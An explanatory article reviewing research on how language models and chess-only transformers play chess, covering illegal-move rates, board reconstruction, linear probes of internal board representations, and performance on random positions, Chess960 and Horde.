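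The failure rate on retries matters for any test that allows them. A model that fails on 2% of first attempts and gets one retry per move would forfeit fewer than 2% of its 40-move games if retries also failed 2% of the time, but about half if they failed 91% of the time. Recent reasoning models probably recover more often than gpt-3.5-turbo did, since they can work through the position again, but their first-attempt failure rate alone doesn't show how often they recover.

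### Crowded boards and long games

Language models play illegal moves more often when more pieces are on the board. Liu and colleagues pooled the attempts of all their models and found that 5.48% were illegal with 24 or more pieces, 3.09% with 12 to 24, and 1.60% with fewer than 12. They attribute this to endgames being simpler. Fewer pieces do mean fewer blocked lines and pins to overlook.

The number of legal moves has a less regular effect. The share of illegal attempts was 4.83% in positions with more than 30 legal moves, 2.09% in those with 10 to 20, and 2.73% in those with fewer than 10. Many positions with fewer than 10 legal moves are checks, in which most normal-looking moves are illegal, which may explain the increase.

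The drop in illegal moves during endgames is probably due in part to which models reached that stage. Models without a list of legal moves often forfeited early. DeepSeek-V3, for example, lost 14 blitz games without a list, all by forfeit and after 11 moves on average. The endgame positions therefore came mostly from games with a list, which makes illegal moves rarer at any stage.

Kuo and colleagues found the opposite, that illegal attempts became more frequent as games went on. Their model was given only the moves, so it had more to keep track of in longer games. Most ChessArena modes supply a new FEN on every turn, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from the moves. The two results are compatible if long games make the board harder to reconstruct but having fewer pieces makes the rules easier to apply.

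### Lists of legal moves

Giving a model a list of legal moves prevents most illegal moves but not all. In one ChessArena test on single positions, GPT-4.1 in blitz mode gave a legal move 98.2% of the time with a list and 68.4% without. When there was no list, adding the game's PGN to the FEN raised the rate to 75.4%, while adding the history in coordinate notation raised it only to 70.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that PGN helps because it resembles the model's training data. With a list, neither kind of history improved the rate.

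Some models choose a move that is not on the list of legal moves in the prompt. In ChessArena games with such a list, this happened on 1.6% of attempts for GPT-4.1 in blitz mode and 5.9% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, a non-reasoning model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The rate was 43.5% for Seed-Coder-8B, a small ByteDance model built for programming. Ignorance of the rules can't explain these errors, because the model only had to copy a move from the prompt.

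Giving a model a list of legal moves can also make it choose worse moves. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of ChessArena's puzzles without a list and only 7.2% with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 19.9% to 14.0%, and o3 from 58.6% to 55.6%. Liu and colleagues noticed that some non-reasoning models often picked a move without analysis when they had a list. Without one, they went through the pieces and considered what each could do. However, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did slightly better on the puzzles with a list. A test that provides a list may understate how well a model can choose moves and hide how often it would break the rules.

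Verbal reminders did not help the early chat model. Kuo and colleagues added a request not to make illegal moves, and the share of turns with an illegal attempt stayed about the same, at 27%. Adding a summary of the rules raised it to 33%, although the model could already recite the rules correctly. When the researchers told the model which of its attempts had been illegal, the share fell slightly to 23%, but those turns averaged 9.3 illegal attempts. The model avoided repeating the moves it had already tried but tried other illegal ones.

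### Do people who know the rules make these mistakes?

Kuo and colleagues describe illegal moves as extremely uncommon among human players but give no figures. Direct counts are hard to find, especially for blitz and blindfold games. Online chess boards don't accept illegal moves, so databases of online games don't record attempts to play them.

The claim is almost certainly right for slow games with a board in view. If tournament players attempted illegal moves on 0.5% of turns, as GPT-6 Astra does, a round of 100 games with 40 moves per side would produce about 40 illegal attempts. Arbiters at slow tournaments see far fewer. The claim is less certain for blitz, because a player with seconds left can easily overlook a check.

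A model that receives only the moves is more fairly compared with a person playing blindfold chess. In ChessArena's single-position test without a list of legal moves, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time when it had the FEN and 86.9% when it had only the moves. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 82.5% to 44.6%. An ordinary club player might also attempt many illegal moves after dozens of moves without a board. Without measurements of such players, it is unclear whether these models did worse than people would under the same conditions.

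However often people play illegal moves, language models are very unlikely to have learned to play them from game records, which contain millions of human blunders but almost no illegal moves.

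## Do language models know where the pieces are?

A language model that plays an illegal move may have lost track of where the pieces are, or it may have tracked them correctly and broken a rule anyway. In the example position, a model could play the illegal "Nd4" because it still places Black's pawn on d7, or because it places every piece correctly but fails to account for the pin. Since the move is the same in both cases, researchers have tried to tell the causes apart by asking models questions about the board and, in small chess-only models, by reading the board from the network's internal numbers.

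### Rebuilding the board from the moves

Liu and colleagues took 100 positions from ChessArena's blindfold mode and asked two reasoning models from 2025 to write down the board from the moves alone. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% of the positions right, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 got 1%.

The models may know much of a position even when these scores count their answer as wrong. If a rebuilt FEN has to match exactly, one misplaced pawn or a wrong move counter fails it, and many of the answers did have the wrong move number. A model that gets each square right 95% of the time would get all 64 right in only about 4% of positions, assuming independent errors. The games were also long, averaging about 47 moves by each side.

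Some answers failed more completely. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Doubao-Seed-1.6 starts to list White's knight moves, reaches a move from f7 to h8, and then keeps listing moves back and forth between those two squares.

When given the position as a FEN, both models identified the piece on a named square in all 200 test questions, and at least 98% of the moves they listed for that piece were legal. Their illegal moves in blindfold play therefore come largely from mistakes about where the pieces are.

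### Legal moves without a board

Non-reasoning models behaved quite differently. The table shows how often each model's move was legal and how often it was one of Stockfish's top three, on the same positions with and without the board. No model had a list of legal moves.

| Model | Legal, board given | Legal, moves only | Top three, board given | Top three, moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
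| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (reasoning) | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |

The three non-reasoning models gave legal moves at least as often without the board as with it, but this doesn't mean that they tracked the game well. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move in the conversation. In the example they print, White has just moved a bishop from f1 to h3, and GPT-4.1 moves it on to e6. A piece that has just moved is still on its new square unless the opponent captured it, so this method often gives a legal move even if the model has no record of the other pieces. The moves are poor, though. GPT-4.1 chose one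 of the top three moves 20.2% of the time, not far above the 14.8% for a player that picks legal moves at random.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the same example described the board incompletely. It said the white piece on e7 was either a rook or a queen, then moved it along the row to a7. Either piece can make that move, so the move didn't depend on which it was.

The reasoning models' illegal attempts came later in the game than their legal moves, but GPT-4.1's did not. DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after an average of 72 half-moves (moves by one side) and its illegal attempts after 112. For o3 the figures were 88 and 129, and for GPT-4.1 both were 94. This is what one would expect if the reasoning models replay the game and eventually lose track, while GPT-4.1 hardly replays it at all. A legal-move rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model knows the board. Doubao-Seed-1.6, for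 example, gave a legal move in 43.6% of blindfold positions but rebuilt only 1% of the boards.

### Questions about a board in view

When a model is given the board, questions about single pieces can help separate misreading the board from misapplying the rules. ChessArena tested two non-reasoning models this way. GPT-4.1 named the piece on a given square correctly 98.0% of the time, but about 11% of the moves it then listed for that piece were illegal. DeepSeek-V3 named 97.0% of the pieces correctly, and about 18% of its listed moves were illegal. These results suggest that the models misapply the rules, but misreading other squares could also produce illegal moves. A rook's legal moves depend on the pieces in its way, and a model that names the rook correctly may still have misplaced the pawn in front of it.

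Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, built a larger set of such questions. Its "structural" part has 11 tasks of 100 questions each, and every question starts from a FEN:

- Five tasks concern pieces and the squares they attack. The model lists every piece on the board, names the piece giving check, or lists the squares where a given piece can capture, can move without capturing, or protects a piece of its own side.
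- Three ask for moves: all the legal moves of one piece, all the legal moves in the position, or all the moves that give check.
- Three ask the model to apply a sequence of 1 to 5, 6 to 10, or 11 to 15 half-moves and write the resulting FEN.

The scoring is strict. If a position has 35 legal moves and the model lists 34 of them, the answer counts as wrong.

GPT-5, with reasoning at medium effort, answered 97% of the 1,100 structural questions correctly, which leaves between 30 and 40 failures. Even if all of them were on the 300 replay questions, GPT-5 wrote the exact position at least 87% of the time. It was weaker at evaluating positions, scoring only 40% when it had to choose among five engine evaluations, where guessing would give 20%. Without reasoning, its score over all 3,500 questions in the benchmark fell from 79.3% to 44.0%.

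The gap between GPT-5's replay scores and DeepSeek-R1's 5% is partly due to differences between the tasks. ChessQA supplies a starting board and at most 15 half-moves, while ChessArena's blindfold games averaged about 94 half-moves from the initial position.

Wen and colleagues also read GPT-5's wrong answers. Some misplaced a knight or invented a piece, some got the rules wrong, and some contained a sound analysis but a wrong final move. So both causes of illegal moves still occurred in the best model tested, though the paper gives no count of each.

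An experiment with two weaker models tests the effect of misreading more directly. The researchers added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to each prompt. The list only repeats information in the FEN, so a model that reads the FEN perfectly should gain little. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%. One of the 50 tasks is to produce exactly this list, but it makes up less than 3% of the questions, so it can't explain most of the gain. These models evidently got many questions wrong because they misread the FEN, including some questions that look like tests of rules or tactics.

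### Newer models and conflicting boards

More recent models appear in Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, a May 2026 benchmark for false statements about a known environment. Its chess part takes positions from Lichess puzzles, plays 14 random legal moves, and shows the model a text drawing of the board. The first kind of question asks whether a piece can capture another, has a defender, or can be taken for free. Another asks what would be true after one or two further moves. A third removes the board, gives a long list of moves, and asks about the captures in it. These are the error rates:

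| Model | Reasoning | Board in view | After further moves | Captures, no board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | medium | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | medium | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 28.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 47.3% | 43.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | none | 51.3% | 53.0% | 91.7% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made one mistake in about 348 questions. Without reasoning, it was wrong on nearly half of the questions about a board it was shown. If those are yes-or-no questions, as their names in the benchmark suggest, it did about as well as guessing. Part of the difference comes from the answer limit. Non-reasoning models had 256 tokens, while reasoning models had a further 16,000 to think in, so the comparison doesn't isolate what a model can tell without working through the position. Still, the result is consistent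 with ChessQA's finding that having room to work through the position matters a great deal.

The test without a board is easier than reconstructing the board, because a model can count captures as they occur without tracking the pieces that capture nothing. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also based on only 48 questions, and a model with a true error rate of 5% would answer all 48 correctly about one time in twelve.

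Some runs added a FEN in which two pieces had swapped places, contradicting the drawing. The drawing still determined the correct answers. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, which shows that it mostly relied on the drawing but sometimes followed the faulty FEN. GPT-4o's error rate on a question about legal moves in standard notation instead fell from 90% to 46% when it received the wrong FEN. A FEN with two errors apparently helped it more than a correct drawing, perhaps because its training data contained many more FENs than drawings of this kind.

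### How a linear probe works

Asking a model where the pieces are shows only what it writes. It might represent the board correctly but not use that representation in its answer, or it might answer well using a shortcut that doesn't require representing the board. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that someone trains to read one fact from these numbers. For chess it works like this:

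1. Take a trained model and leave its parameters unchanged.
2. Run it on many games. After each move, record the activations at one layer, a list of numbers **x**, together with the true board.
3. For each of the 64 squares, define 13 possible contents: six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, or nothing.
4. For each possibility *k*, compute a score **w**ₖ · **x** + *b*ₖ, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The probe's guess is the possibility with the highest score.
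5. Adjust the weights until the guesses match the recorded boards as often as possible, then test the probe on new games.

Researchers deliberately use a simple classifier because a more powerful one might work out the board for itself from traces of the moves, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. A weighted sum can't replay a game, so if it can locate the pieces, the network has already computed most of what is needed to locate them.

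A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this objection for the board game Othello and compares the network to a climate model. Scientists may be able to read jet streams off a climate model's state, but nobody would say the model understands them.

### Boards inside chess-only models

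The models in the chess probing studies described here were small transformers trained only on chess, not general language models. Probing requires a model's activations, which outsiders can't obtain for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Toshniwal and colleagues found in 2021 that a transformer trained only on chess games can learn to track pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy, given enough games. It did worse with few games, but adding parts of the board state to the training text helped a lot. The researchers judged the models by their outputs.

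*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) examines the activations of a language model trained on chess games. The surprising play of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct prompted the work, as did earlier research that had found board states in a network trained on Othello moves. The post describes a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 5 million games to predict the next character of the PGN without being given the board or the rules. The model reached a rating of about 1300, and linear probes could read both the board and an estimate of the players' strength from its activations. Karvonen later reported a model rated about 1500 in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, and turned the work into a paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024).

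Estimating the players' strength should help such a model predict their moves, because weak and strong players choose different moves from the same position. Knowing the board also helps, since it rules out most conceivable moves. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a small chess transformer could compute the board from the moves.

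### Forcing illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, asked whether such models have learned the rules. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves one available, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

Researchers trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. The games came from human play, engines, or random legal moves. Models trained on the larger sets played legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games.

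Then an attacker played White against each model. The attacker made only legal moves, but it could read the model's probabilities. On each turn it chose the move *a* that maximised

max *P*(*b* | game so far, *a*), over all illegal replies *b*

This attack searched for the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each attack began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the training games. The best attack succeeded nearly every time against most of the models. It forced an illegal move in only about 39% of games against the model trained by ordinary prediction on 16 million human games from Lichess, compared with 97% against a comparable model trained on 10 million random games.

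This doesn't settle how the models work, because the attacker searches for mistakes every turn, and even a model with a good picture of the board and only rare gaps would fail fairly often. Changing the opening is more informative. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves instead, the Lichess model failed in 67% of games after 10 random moves by each side, 79% after 20, and 86% after 30. Its failure rate against an opponent that moved at random also rose, from 11% with familiar openings to 50% after the longest random ones.

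Balogh and Jelasity think the model looked reliable because it steers games back towards familiar positions. It has learned to predict the few sensible moves in a position, and these are nearly always legal as long as the game stays normal. Training only on played moves also does little to teach it the difference between an illegal move and a terrible one, because both are rare in the games.

### Does the model use the board that a probe finds?

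If a model uses an internal board to pick its moves, corrupting that board should make it play illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with a second attacker, which chose the legal move that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This attacker made the Lichess model play an illegal move in only about 6% of games, less often than random moves did.

They also checked the illegal moves that this attacker forced. If the model was following a wrong internal board, its illegal move should be legal on the board that the probe read. This was true of 19% of the Lichess model's illegal moves, so a mistaken board, at least as the probe read it, can't account for the other 81%. For models trained on only 500,000 games, the share ranged from 26% to 58%. Wrong internal boards therefore seem to explain more of the errors in models with little training data. In the best-trained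 models, most errors look like a failure to use a board that the network had worked out.

Two other results support this. Training a model to predict the board as well as the next move barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were nearly at right angles to those that would most improve the next move, so improving one would barely affect the other.

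This evidence is limited because the probes read only the last layer, just before the network outputs a move. The network could use its representation of the board in earlier layers to compute a move, and the board could still be readable in the last layer without being used there. Disturbing the last layer would then show no effect, even though the move had depended on the board. A more direct test is to edit the activations at an earlier layer, so that a probe there reads a different board, and see whether the model's moves change to match. Balogh and Jelasity cite Karvonen's paper for the view that the board causally affects the next move. Their own results make that doubtful for the last layer but don't rule it out for earlier ones.

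### A board model or a patchwork of rules?

The chess-only networks may have a real but imperfect model of the board. This would explain why a simple probe can find the pieces in a network that never saw a board, and why the networks still play legally in new games. Memorised sequences can't explain that legal play, because most games soon reach positions that no earlier game contained. Moves that were illegal even on the probe's board are harder to explain with an imperfect board model alone. To explain those, the rules the networks apply to the board must be faulty too.

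Instead of tracking the board, a model may rely on a patchwork of local rules that work in common positions. Balogh and Jelasity cite earlier work that found such a patchwork in a network trained on Othello. It would explain why attacks succeed more often after random openings, where the usual regularities no longer hold. It would also explain another of their findings, that many models suddenly became unreliable once a game ran longer than any in the training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so a network that updated a board move by move should not fail there.

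In Balogh and Jelasity's account, the sceptical argument comes mainly from Vafa and colleagues (2024), who argued that next-move accuracy is misleading because a model with a badly wrong picture of the world can still score highly on ordinary sequences. Their test compares the sequences a model accepts with those the true rules allow, and the models they tested failed it. The Lichess model fits this argument well, since it was nearly perfect on test games but often failed after random openings.

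A patchwork of rules of thumb can also produce a board that a probe can read. In coordinate notation, the piece on a square is whichever one last arrived there, unless it has since left or been captured. A network could learn this separately for each square, with a few exceptions such as castling, and a probe would then find what is on all 64 squares. The network would have a record of where the pieces stand, but it might still judge whether a move is legal by rules of thumb that don't use that record. The two readings therefore differ mainly about whether the network uses the board when it chooses a move. On present evidence, it seems most likely that these networks track the pieces quite well but apply the rules of chess piecemeal.

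It is uncertain how far this applies to general language models, which are far larger than the small networks, though chess is a small part of their training. GPT-4.1's habit of moving the same piece again is a simple local rule, but it doesn't show whether the model also had a more accurate representation of the board that it didn't use. Reasoning models, unlike the small networks, can write the position down and refer back to it. Their representation of the board is then partly in the text. If they write a knight on the wrong square, the error can affect every later step, but they also have a chance to notice it.

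## What happens in positions unlike those in human games?

If language models play by rules of thumb that work in ordinary games, they should make more mistakes in positions that look nothing like those games. Balogh and Jelasity saw this in small chess-only networks, which made illegal moves more often after random openings. Anyone can run the same test on general language models by sending them a strange position and checking the reply.

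Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) report the fullest test of this kind in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave the same 1,500 positions to five language models and to Lc0. Because Lc0 never trained on human games, including it lets us check how much worse such a player also does in unusual positions.

### Three sets of 500 positions

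The positions fall into three sets of 500, each further from human play than the one before:

- Common openings: positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of 2.7 million games between players rated 2200 or higher.
- Random moves: positions reached after ten random legal moves by each side, excluding any found in the database.
- Random placement: both kings on random squares, plus up to ten random pieces per side on random empty squares. The only restrictions are basic ones, such as no more than eight pawns or one queen per side. The side that has just moved may not be in check.

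The database is a proxy for the models' training data, which their developers don't disclose. That data may contain few of the common openings, and some of the random-move positions resemble boards from beginners' games. However, a random arrangement of about 20 pieces has almost certainly never appeared in any text.

Each model received only the position's FEN. It had to name the best move in both standard and coordinate notation and give a short reason, with no list of legal moves and no retries. The score was the move's centipawn loss, measured by Stockfish 17.1 and capped at 1,000. An illegal move or an unreadable answer scored 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate.

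### Illegal moves on strange boards

Every model played more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Common openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | none | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
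| GPT-5 | moderate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The GPT figures are for moves written in coordinate notation and the other two are for standard notation, but the pattern was the same in both. The GPT answers date from September and October 2025, and the others from March 2026.

Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on random placements overstates how often it broke the rules. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and it reached that limit on 200 of the 500 placements after starting to reason in text, although the prompt asked for only the answer. Almost all of these cut-off answers counted as illegal moves, and they make up more than half of Claude's illegal total. Among the finished answers, 54.3% were illegal, close to Gemini's rate. The finished answers may come from easier positions, so this figure isn't an estimate of how Claude would have done with a higher limit.

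Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise. They argue that the rules are the same in every position and that checking a move against them takes no judgement, so a player that knows the rules should follow them just as reliably on a strange board, though perhaps more slowly.

### Kings in check

A player has many more chances to break the rules when the king is in check. Random placement leaves kings exposed among enemy pieces, so the side to move is in check in 54.0% of those positions, compared with 3.4% after random moves and 0.4% (two positions out of 500) in common openings.

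Between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on random placements came in positions where it was in check. GPT-5 at moderate effort played an illegal move in 21.9% of the random placements where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. If it had been in check as rarely as in the common openings, its illegal-move rate would have been about 1%.

Unfamiliarity alone caused hardly any illegal moves for GPT-5 with reasoning. Only about two of its 230 moves broke the rules when it wasn't in check. Unfamiliarity affected the non-reasoning models more. Even when GPT-4o wasn't in check, its illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% in positions with randomly placed pieces, so checks explain only part of its decline.

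Checks may also be harder to handle on an unfamiliar board. GPT-5 at moderate effort was in check in 17 of the random-move positions and answered legally every time. If it failed as often there as on random placements, the chance of 17 legal answers would be about 1.5%. Some of the difference may come from the checks themselves, since a check on a scattered board could be harder to see in a FEN or have fewer legal answers. A better test would match the positions on check and on the number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues list positions matched on material and legal moves as future work.

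### Splitting GPT-5's losses

At moderate effort, GPT-5 lost an average of 11.72 centipawns per move in common openings and 298.81 on random placements. The second figure combines illegal moves, which cost 1,000 each, with poor legal ones. The rates in and out of check allow us to separate the two:

1. GPT-5 was in check in 270 positions and played an illegal move in 21.9% of them, which is 59 moves.
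2. It was not in check in the other 230 and played an illegal move in 0.9% of them, which is 2 moves.
3. These 61 illegal moves contribute 61 × 1,000 / 500 = 122 centipawns to the average.
4. The remaining 177 come from the 439 legal moves, which therefore lost about 201 centipawns each.

Illegal moves account for about 41% of the loss and poor legal moves for 59%. The illegal-move share depends on the penalty assigned to each illegal move. If that penalty were 500, the average loss would be 238 instead of 299.

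Pleiss and colleagues compare the average loss to giving away a knight or bishop on every move, but the standard deviation was 428 centipawns, so GPT-5's play was much more uneven than this comparison suggests. In one of their example positions, White is in check and has a pawn close to promotion. The right move, which Lc0 found, moves the king out of check and keeps the pawn. At minimal effort, GPT-5 played an illegal knight move that left the king in check. At moderate effort, it answered the check by capturing a piece with the knight, as the random mover also did. That move is legal, but it lets Black stop the pawn and lost 992 centipawns.

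### The same positions given to Lc0

Lc0 ran on a laptop with a medium-sized network and had two seconds per position. It played no illegal moves, since its code removes them, but it also lost more centipawns as the positions became stranger. The table compares it with GPT-5 at moderate effort. The two figures for the middle set were calculated from each player's average over all three sets.

| Positions | GPT-5 | Lc0 | GPT-5's loss divided by Lc0's |
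|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 11.72 | 3.91 | 3.0 |
| Random moves | about 72 | about 18 | 4.1 |
| Random placement | 298.81 | 53.73 | 5.6 |
| Random placement, GPT-5's legal moves only | about 201 | 53.73 | 3.7 |

Lc0's loss per move was about 14 times as large in positions with randomly placed pieces as in common openings, and GPT-5's was about 25 times as large. The increase was 50 centipawns per move for Lc0 and 287 for GPT-5.

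The ratios measure how much each player's errors grew relative to its own loss in the openings. They suggest a large relative increase is normal on these boards, even for a very strong engine. But they depend heavily on the small opening losses. If Lc0 had lost 8 centipawns per opening move instead of 4, which would make no practical difference to its play, its increase would have been 7 times instead of 14. The 95% interval for GPT-5's opening loss is roughly 8 to 16 centipawns, so its ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39.

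The absolute losses measure how much worse the moves were, and by this measure GPT-5 declined far more. But it was already the weaker player, and weaker players lose more in positions where mistakes do more damage. Neither measure alone shows that GPT-5 has a blind spot, which would require it to do worse than its general strength predicts.

Dividing GPT-5's loss by Lc0's in each set comes closer to testing that. The ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.6, so GPT-5 falls further behind as positions get stranger. Without its illegal moves, though, it is no further behind on random placements than after random moves. The extra gap on random placements therefore comes mostly from GPT-5's illegal moves in check. This comparison is rough because leaving out the illegal moves removes 61 positions from GPT-5's average but not from Lc0's.

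Lc0's own centipawn loss may increase on random boards for several reasons. One side is typically ahead by about five pawns, the value of a rook, judging by how much the material varies. Lc0's network learned to estimate results, not material, so in a won position it has little basis for ranking the move that wins by the most above other winning moves. Choosing one of those other moves adds to centipawn loss even if the result is never in doubt. Mistakes also lose more centipawns when kings are exposed and pieces undefended.

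Random boards are also unfamiliar to Lc0, since its training games start from the normal position. Its increase could therefore reflect harder positions, its own lack of practice, or both. Separating these causes would require an engine of about the same strength that doesn't depend on training games, such as an older one that searches using a handwritten evaluation function.

### What reasoning changes

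At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost about 51 centipawns per move in common openings and 846 on random placements. Moderate effort reduced both losses, but the loss in common openings fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio between them grew from about 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions, but the absolute gap shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. The scoring also limited the ratio at minimal effort, because it caps the loss at 1,000 centipawns per position and GPT-5 was already close to that limit on random placements.

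GPT-5 also used far more tokens on unfamiliar positions, averaging 3,426 for a common opening, 11,800 for a position reached by random moves and 16,953 for randomly placed pieces. Its loss fell by 22.5% per thousand tokens in the openings but by only 3.8% on random placements. Pleiss and colleagues think this suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has memorised.

On that measure, even perfect play on random placements would have looked much less efficient than play in the openings did. A loss can fall by at most 100%, so with 16,953 tokens the greatest possible improvement is 5.9% per thousand tokens.

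The illegal-move rates support the opposite conclusion. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate from 21.0% to zero in positions reached by random moves, and from 65.0% to 12.4% in positions with randomly placed pieces. GPT-5 can't have recalled those positions, because they were new. More likely, it used the extra text to work out which pieces attack which squares, and sometimes still missed a check.

Without reasoning, newer models improved much less on random placements. GPT-4o's legal moves there lost 535 centipawns on average and those of GPT-5 at minimal effort lost 537, no better than random legal moves. In common openings, the legal moves of GPT-5 at minimal effort lost only about a quarter as much as random ones.

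### A chess-only network on stranger boards

On boards unlike its training data, a chess-only network kept to the rules much better. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish 16's moves in about 525 million positions from human games on Lichess. The network plays without search, and in these tests no program removed its illegal moves.

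The researchers left out every training position with more pieces of one kind than a game starts with, such as three white queens. They also left out positions where one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise when a pawn promotes, but the network had never seen them. These were its results on 959 or 1,000 boards of each kind:

| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
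|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last kind of position has up to 15 white knights. The network still played a legal move nine times out of ten, which would be hard to do by matching positions from memory. It rarely chose the same move as Stockfish, but White has so many ways to win on those boards that disagreement is weak evidence of a bad move.

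The chess-only network did far better here than Gemini or Claude did on random placements, but Black has only a king on these boards, so White can never be in check and no white piece can be pinned. The fairer comparison is with random placements that don't involve check, where GPT-5 at moderate effort played legal moves 99.1% of the time and GPT-4o 48.3%. The network clearly did better than GPT-4o, a non-reasoning general model, but not better than GPT-5 with reasoning, although the boards differ too much for an exact comparison.

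On 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, 342 of which contained a pin, the network played only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece. As with the failures in check, the piece moved in a way its type allows, but the move left the king under attack.

Training only on chess doesn't guarantee such results. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three much smaller networks and tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate. A network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions played legal moves 98.5% of the time. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from games between Stockfish and weaker versions of itself, did so 28.3% of the time. The second network's training positions were less like the test puzzles, but there were also over 200 times fewer of them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

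### Chess960 and Horde

Chess variants allow tests of whole games that begin from unfamiliar positions. The best known is Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 to make memorised openings useless. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) explains that the variant shuffles the pieces on the back row, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and the king must start between the rooks. Everything else is nearly the same as in ordinary chess.

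In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, which gives one of the Chess960 positions, and asked GPT-4 whether short openings were legal. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 87.8% with the standard setup to 53.6% with the swapped one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 could correctly give the new squares of the knights and bishops, so the failure was in applying the change when judging moves. GPT-4 was an early chat model, and the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

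Mészáros and colleagues entered their chess-only transformer in tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish. It scored 61% and finished third of six in ordinary chess, but scored 36% and finished fifth in Chess960. Its relative rating fell by almost 200 points, though 99.4% of its moves were still legal.

A lack of memorised openings can't fully explain the drop. In each Chess960 game of the tournament, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the transformer never had to play the opening. The transformer evidently played worse in the middlegames that follow unusual starting positions.

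Its choice of first moves does show habits carried over from ordinary chess. In the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions, it moved the pawn on the c-file or d-file two squares 72% of the time, compared with 28% for Stockfish, which spread its choices more widely. These two moves are common openings in ordinary chess, but in Chess960 the pieces behind those pawns change from game to game, and so does the best way to bring them out.

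The transformer held up better on Lichess, where its opponents included both humans and programs. It was rated above 48.5% of players in ordinary bullet chess (very fast games) and above 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches every position afresh. Their explanation is plausible, but the Lichess evidence is weak. Different people play Chess960, the rating is based on 100 games, and the transformer's results don't fit its rating of 1571 well. It scored 30% against opponents rated 2041 on average, while a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against an opponent of that strength.

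Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing everything, was much harder for the transformer. It finished last in its tournament with a score of 15%, though 96% of its moves were legal. It won 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White. It was given only the board, so it had no way to learn that Black's aim had changed. As Black it could still win by capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess too.

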